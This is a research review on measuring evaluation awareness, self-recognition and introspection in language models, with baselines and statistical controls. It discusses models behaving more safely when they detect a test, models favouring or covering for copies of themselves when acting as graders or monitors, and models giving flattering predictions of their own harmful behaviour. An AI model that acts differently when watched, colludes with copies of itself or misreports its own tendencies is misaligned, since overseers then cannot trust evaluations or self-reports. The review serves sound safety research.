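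The model's use of the section sign may itself depend mostly on format. When the system prompt identified it as the kind of model that uses the sign, the model marked 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, 14.8% on WildChat and only 5.0% on HarmBench. The training may have encouraged this, because the benchmark examples had the sign and the real conversations did not. But what the model is told can also affect its use of the sign, which appeared in 94.3% of HarmBench answers when the system prompt announced an evaluation.

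### If the behaviour changes anyway

One can reply that it does not matter whether a model recognises a test by its layout. A model can infer its testers' intentions only from its input, so every form of evaluation awareness must rely on cues. If the model behaves better when it sees those cues, the test is misleading, and "awareness" is a reasonable name for the cause.

The reply is right that a shallow cue can invalidate a test. But a change in behaviour does not show that the model recognised anything. A multiple-choice layout, for example, gives a model fewer ways to refuse, so it could change the refusal rate of a model with no concept of a test. The crossed design can separate the effects if researchers measure behaviour in all four sets:

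format effect = average in the two benchmark-format sets − average in the two casual sets

context effect = average in the two test sets − average in the two real-use sets

Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests in benchmark format and 40% in casual format, whether or not they come from a test. The format effect is 30 points and the context effect is zero, so testers could get a realistic result by rewriting their prompts in casual format. Now suppose the model refuses 70% of benchmark-format requests and 60% of casual ones in tests, but 50% and 40% in real use. The format effect is then 10 points and the context effect is 20, so tests with casual prompts would still overstate the real refusal rate by 20 points.

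If researchers tell a model that it is being tested, they don't have to guess which cue it detected. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared a note announcing a formal safety evaluation with one describing ordinary use. Relative to the ordinary-use note, the evaluation note shifted the measured behaviour of four models by 13.8 points on harmful prompts and 3.9 points on benign ones. The paper also used a third note, about response logging only, which helps to separate the effect of being tested from that of being watched.

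A control of this kind can change how a result is interpreted. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered their compliance with harmful requests by an average of 4.8 points. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Together, these results suggest that many models become more careful whenever a prompt stresses that the request is serious. Without the second result, the models would have seemed to behave better because they were being assessed.

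Experiments on activations leave the question open. In the same paper, pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, whereas a model that behaves better when observed would be expected to comply less often. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work that associates models' spontaneous mentions of testing with more refusals and inflated safety scores. But Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment on open models in which adding or removing such mentions had at most a small effect on the answers.

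To make tests harder to recognise, *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) generates seven rewrites of each test prompt and keeps the one that Nguyen and colleagues' probe scores as most like real use. However, if the probe tracks layout, this procedure will remove layout cues and may leave others, such as an implausible story or a lack of real stakes.

### A ladder of baselines

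A new study of evaluation awareness could compare the full model with a series of baselines, each of which can use different or richer cues:

| Baseline | What it receives | What it helps to rule out if it does much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The number of characters | Tests are simply longer or shorter |
| Bag of words | Word counts, such as TF-IDF | The datasets differ in topic or vocabulary |
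| Format alone | Line breaks, numbering and punctuation, with every word replaced by a placeholder | The model recognises benchmark templates |
| Weaker language model | The full text | The cues are easy enough for a small model |
| Full model | The full text | |

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows how to handle the simplest baselines, though its probes detect unsafe prompts rather than evaluations. It compares the probes with four text-only classifiers, which use single words, words and word pairs, short character sequences, or length alone. The classifiers use the same training and test splits as the probes, and the best of the four serves as the baseline.

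The most useful comparison for evaluation awareness is between tests and real requests in the same format. The format-only baseline should then score about 0.5. If it scores higher, say 0.62, rewriting the prompts to match has left traces in the layout, and researchers should repair the prompts before interpreting any other results. They should also hold out whole datasets for testing, since otherwise a bag-of-words classifier and a probe can both succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For longer transcripts, the same model should write both the test and the real conversations.

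The weaker language model should be measured the same way as the full one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance when asked to identify evaluations, yet a probe on one of them reached 0.86. Comparing one model's probe score with the other's answers would therefore mix the effect of model size with the effect of the measurement method. When a probe is compared with a random direction, the layer for each should also be chosen from the same set.

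Suppose that, on unfamiliar datasets and within one format, length scores 0.53, the bag of words 0.70, the weaker language model 0.74 and the full model 0.85. The bag of words recovers 57% of the full model's margin above 0.5, so vocabulary alone could account for much of the result. The full model's lead over the bag of words and the weaker model would still be fairly good evidence that it can use something they can't. If the bag of words scored 0.84 instead, the study would show little more than that its tests and real requests use different words.

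The baselines overlap, so the gaps between their scores don't measure separate contributions. For example, a bag of words picks up part of the layout from words like "Question" and "Answer". Beating all the baselines shows only that a model can recognise tests. To find out whether it acts on this, researchers would have to measure its behaviour on the same prompts, preferably without asking it about tests.

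## Testing claims that a model knows itself

Situational awareness also includes what a model knows about itself. Researchers often test this by checking whether a model recognises text it wrote and whether it can report its own internal states or likely behaviour. A model that recognises its own work might favour it when grading answers, or cover for a copy of itself that it is supposed to monitor. If models could report their states accurately, developers could learn about a model's goals by asking it.

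In these tests, the weakened baseline can use the same text as the full model but has no access to the full model's internals. It may be a rule such as "choose the longer answer", a trained classifier or another language model. If it does as well as the full model, passing the test does not require access to those internals.

### The author's vocabulary

AI models have recognisable writing habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then trained a neural network to identify which model wrote an answer, first from the full text and then from reduced versions of it. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

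| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words, shuffled | 88.9% |
| The same letters, shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by placeholders | 73.1% |

Shuffling the words leaves 89% of the full classifier's gain over the guessing rate, and shuffling the letters leaves 25%. A linear classifier using TF-IDF on words and word pairs scored 85.5%. It picked up words and phrases such as "certainly" and "overall" in GPT-4o's answers and "according to" and "based on" in Claude's.

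A model could therefore pick out its own answers by vocabulary, as these classifiers do. It would need to associate certain habits with its own name, but it would not need access to its internal states.

### Longer code

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models use such cues when asked to recognize their own code. Five models wrote solutions to 257 short Python problems. Each model then saw one of its own solutions beside another model's and had to pick its own, without any examples to learn from.

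Across 14 pairings, accuracy ranged from 29% to 84%. It had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. These five pairings show the pattern:

| Model choosing | Other author | Accuracy | Own solution longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% |
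| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 6% |

GPT-5's score of 81.9% is weak evidence of self-recognition, because simple rules scored higher on the same pairs. Choosing the longer solution scored 97.5%, and choosing the one with a docstring (a description written inside the code) scored 91.8%. Most of the models seemed to assume that the longer, better documented solution was theirs. This made Claude Haiku appear good at recognizing its own solutions when they were paired with DeepSeek's, and bad at it when they were paired with GPT-5's.

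To test this explanation, Barkhordar and Thapa normalised the code by removing docstrings, comments and type annotations, giving local variables generic names and standardising the layout. The programs still passed the same tests, but GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell to 45.2%. They re-ran 12 comparisons in all, including some in which a model had to identify another model's code. In ten, accuracy was between 44% and 58%, not clearly different from chance. The other two results followed differences in length that remained after normalisation.

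They also trained a small classifier on short character sequences, using different problems for training and testing. On pairs that included GPT-5's normalised code, it identified the author 93–96% of the time. When asked directly, no model exceeded 58% on those pairs.

Here the baseline outperforms the full model, as in some of the biology comparisons. The classifier's high score shows that usable cues remained after normalisation and that the models did not use them when asked. If the classifier had also scored near 50%, the models might have failed only because normalisation had removed every cue. The comparison does not show that the models are unable to use the cues, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the models had none. Barkhordar and Thapa cite work in which fine-tuning substantially improved self-recognition.

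The same cues explained the one clear case of a model favouring its own code. When asked which solution was better, without being told which model wrote each, Claude Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's solution on the same problems 63–64% of the time. After normalisation, Claude's preference was no longer distinguishable from theirs.

These results cover short programs, and GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five. The confidence intervals for the ten results near chance extend up to 14 points from 50%, so the tests could have missed a modest ability.

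### Right distinction, wrong name

A score far below chance can reveal that a model has an ability but applies it wrongly. In another of Barkhordar and Thapa's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was given two solutions, one written by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When asked to pick Opus's code, it was right only 7.8% of the time. It could evidently tell the two styles apart but matched them to the wrong models.

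One possible reason is that the judge relied on a stereotype about Claude's code. Claude Haiku put docstrings in 98% of its solutions, whereas Opus did in only 7 of 257. A judge that treated docstrings as a sign of Claude would be wrong about Opus almost every time. The judge may also have attributed the more polished code to the model it associated with higher quality. Averaging the resulting low score with scores above 50% could make a consistent error look like guessing.

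A very high score can also be misleading. An early version of the prompt listed the two authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most judges scored 86–99%. Later prompts randomised the order of the names independently of the order of the solutions.

### Always answering "no"

Self-recognition tests that show one text at a time and ask "Did you write this?" have a further problem. If one text in ten is the model's own, a model that always answers "no" scores 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two kinds of text equal weight:

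balanced accuracy = ½ · [share of "yes" on own texts + share of "no" on others' texts]

The last row of this table is a hypothetical model with a real ability to recognise its own text:

| Answers | "Yes" to own texts | "Yes" to others' texts | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Usually correct | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

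Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, used this one-in-ten design with ten models. Accuracy averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. They count scores below 90% as failures, but the hypothetical model in the last row would also fail by that standard. The rates of "yes" answers are better evidence. Several models almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts, most of them written by other models. The lowest accuracy, 11.4%, is about what a model would get by always answering "yes".

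The models did no better when they had to choose the author from a list of all ten. Their accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts.

Barkhordar and Thapa's single-text test gave similar results, with balanced accuracy between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 trials. Grok had the highest balanced accuracy, on a set of data-analysis problems, where it said it had written 89% of its own solutions and 72% of other models'. Since a third of the solutions were its own, always answering "no" would have given an ordinary accuracy of 66.7%, but Grok's was about 48%, which would have ranked it near the bottom.

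*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-recognition. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave a probability of 0.85–0.88 to having written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero to having written text by people. But it was similarly confident that it had written summaries from the base model, the version without instruction tuning. It may therefore have been recognising a kind of text that it could have written.

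When the same model wrote summaries in character, whether it claimed them as its own depended on the character. It gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. It was less likely to claim a summary that was harder to predict in its usual assistant character than in the character used to write it. A reader of the text doesn't have access to the model's own predictions, so they could in principle support real self-recognition. Researchers could test this by checking whether a closely related model's predictions explain the claims equally well.

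### Privileged access

Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer of the same text lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) compares it to hunger, which a person can feel but others have to infer from expressions, words or measurements.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. A correct self-report may not meet this definition. In their example, a person wakes up, sees the thermometer that someone used on them in their sleep, and correctly reports a fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

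The usual control is a second model that tries to predict the first. If both have the same evidence about the first model's behaviour, privileged access should give the first model an advantage:

self-advantage = accuracy of A predicting A − accuracy of B predicting A

### Predicting one's own second letter

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this control with GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They described a prompt to the model and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character or whether the answer would favour short-term gains. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the model on the prompt itself and checked the prediction.

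Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained other models on the same number of examples about it. They tested the models on kinds of prompts that the training had not included:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
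|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model predicted it, by 16.7 points for Llama and 12.8 for GPT-4o. If one of them had simply been the better predictor, it would have been more accurate at predicting both models. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

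A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about hypothetical answers. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it had not just memorised facts about how it used to behave.

The models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared on some questions that matter more for safety. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would abandon an answer when challenged, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

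### A second model that is too different

Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data and often continue text differently. Suppose the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount", and Llama would continue with "Fuji" but GPT-4o with "Everest". If each model predicts the second letter of Llama's continuation by generating its own, Llama correctly answers "u" and GPT-4o incorrectly answers "v". Llama would then do better because the continuation being predicted is its own, and a near-copy of Llama might do just as well.

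Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built this objection into their design. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including pairs that differed only in their random seed. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured two preferences:

direct preference = log p(sentence 1) − log p(sentence 2)

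prompted preference = how much more strongly the model chooses sentence 1 when asked which is better English

They then correlated model A's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including A. Similar models should have higher correlations even without introspection. Privileged access would appear as a higher correlation than similarity explains when both sets of preferences come from the same model.

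They found no such advantage. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Its prompted preferences correlated about equally well with the direct preferences of a version with a different random seed. In a second experiment, the models chose which of two words better continued a text. The result was the same across four sets of 1,000 items, which included nonsense sentences and random word sequences with no correct answer for the models to agree on.

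This is a much better control than an unrelated model, but the test may not have encouraged introspection. A model can judge which sentence is better English from general knowledge of grammar, without considering its own probabilities. The models also had no training in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues' models had needed. A stronger test would combine the two designs by taking two versions of a model with different seeds and fine-tuning both to predict the behaviour of one of them.

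### Crazy sentences about elephants

The other study by Song and colleagues examined whether models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token from the model's predictions. Comşa and Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low.

Song and colleagues asked two GPT models and two Gemini models for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). They repeated this three times at each of 21 sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported their temperature as high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting.

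They then compared a model's report on its own sentence with judgements by the same model and by other models that received the prompt and sentence afterwards. They used only low temperatures (up to 0.5) and high ones (at least 1.5). The self-reports were no more accurate than other models' judgements, and neither beat the random baseline.

The experiment shows that a plausible self-report can come entirely from the style of the text. It is less informative about introspection in general, because the program applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities. The network never receives the setting and could detect it only from the tokens the program picks. Over a narrower range, this is difficult even for a trained classifier. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, one identified which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 had produced a text only 37.9% of the time, compared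 with 20% for guessing.

### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeed by self-simulation. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation would compute "Fuji" internally, much as it would if given the prompt directly, and then output the "u". This would explain why the models failed on stories and reviews, which are too long to compute before producing the first token of their answer.

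Whether self-simulation counts as introspection depends on the definition. It meets Binder and colleagues' definition, because a model that behaves differently cannot run the same simulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model must also represent facts about its own representations, such as "I guessed that answer". A model can produce "Fuji" and take its second letter without representing anything about how it arrived at the word.

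For safety, it matters more whether the prediction is useful. Developers can run a model on a short prompt and see what it does, so they gain little from having the model predict its answer. Predictions about rare situations or long tasks would help them much more, but the evidence for a self-advantage is weakest there.

### Injected thoughts and input-only classifiers

Singh and colleagues also re-examined two other kinds of evidence. In one, researchers sort sentences into groups by the model's activations, show the model examples with their group labels, and ask it to label new sentences. Simple classifiers that received only the input embeddings, before the network had combined any words, matched or beat the models, so a model may not need access to its activations to succeed. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost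 to the level of always choosing the most common label.

In the other kind of test, researchers add a direction that represents a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected "thought". The text stays the same, so someone reading only the text could not detect the injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these injections and rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. Singh and colleagues then added a control in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. The models often reported an injected thought here too. Even when given the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not reliably tell the two cases apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

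In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to detect a change in a model's activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was at chance (11.1%). By the end of pre-training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

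This probe reads the model's activations, so it is not a weakened baseline. It shows that the information was available long before the model could report it. A probe also scored 37.2% on the untrained network, so the alteration leaves some readable trace even there. The model does report on its internals when it scores 89.6%, but this may require only reading an obvious trace. When the researchers made the alteration a few layers later, the model's score fell to 37.7%.

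### A theory of AI assistants

Developers would mostly like to know how a model will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pushback, lie under pressure or misuse a tool. They covered nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, including recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the measured rates:

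| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same model about "capable AI agents in general", given the questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |

Removing the model from the question did not make its predictions worse. The 0.35 figure is partly due to averaging several predictions, which cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers, which fit its own behaviour (0.27) only 0.02 better than other models' behaviour (0.25). The study did not detect a greater advantage in larger models, but it could not rule out a small increase.

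The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was to make their predictions more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is therefore poor evidence that it won't.

Fine-tuning models on their own behaviour helped with narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting. *Would this change your answer?* found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves after such training. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, but each predicted the other equally well after training on the same data, even though the differences between the two models should, if anything, have favoured self-prediction.

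### Reports with the right cause

Some later results are more positive. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care about the noise and price of a washing machine. They set the importance of each feature at random, so the model could not infer it from common sense, and they never trained the model to report it.

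After 1,000 training steps, the model already chose well, but the importance it reported for each feature correlated at only 0.25 with the importance implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83. In a follow-up with 32 pairs of models, the parts of the network that affected choices and the parts that affected reports overlapped much more in models with accurate reports (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08). This is evidence that the reports and choices had a common cause inside the model.

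A model's accurate report of its preferences is not evidence of privileged access, since an outsider who had the training choices could work out the same preferences. Atkinson and colleagues used logistic regression to infer them from the model's choices. A report can still be useful without privileged access if the internal state it describes caused it, but checking this requires looking inside the model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that training on altered activations makes reports depend less on correlated cues, but leaves open whether models without such training have privileged access.

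The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. That fits the evidence for short predictions after fine-tuning and for some altered activations. For predicting harmful behaviour, asking another model or asking about AI in general has so far worked about as well as asking the model about itself.
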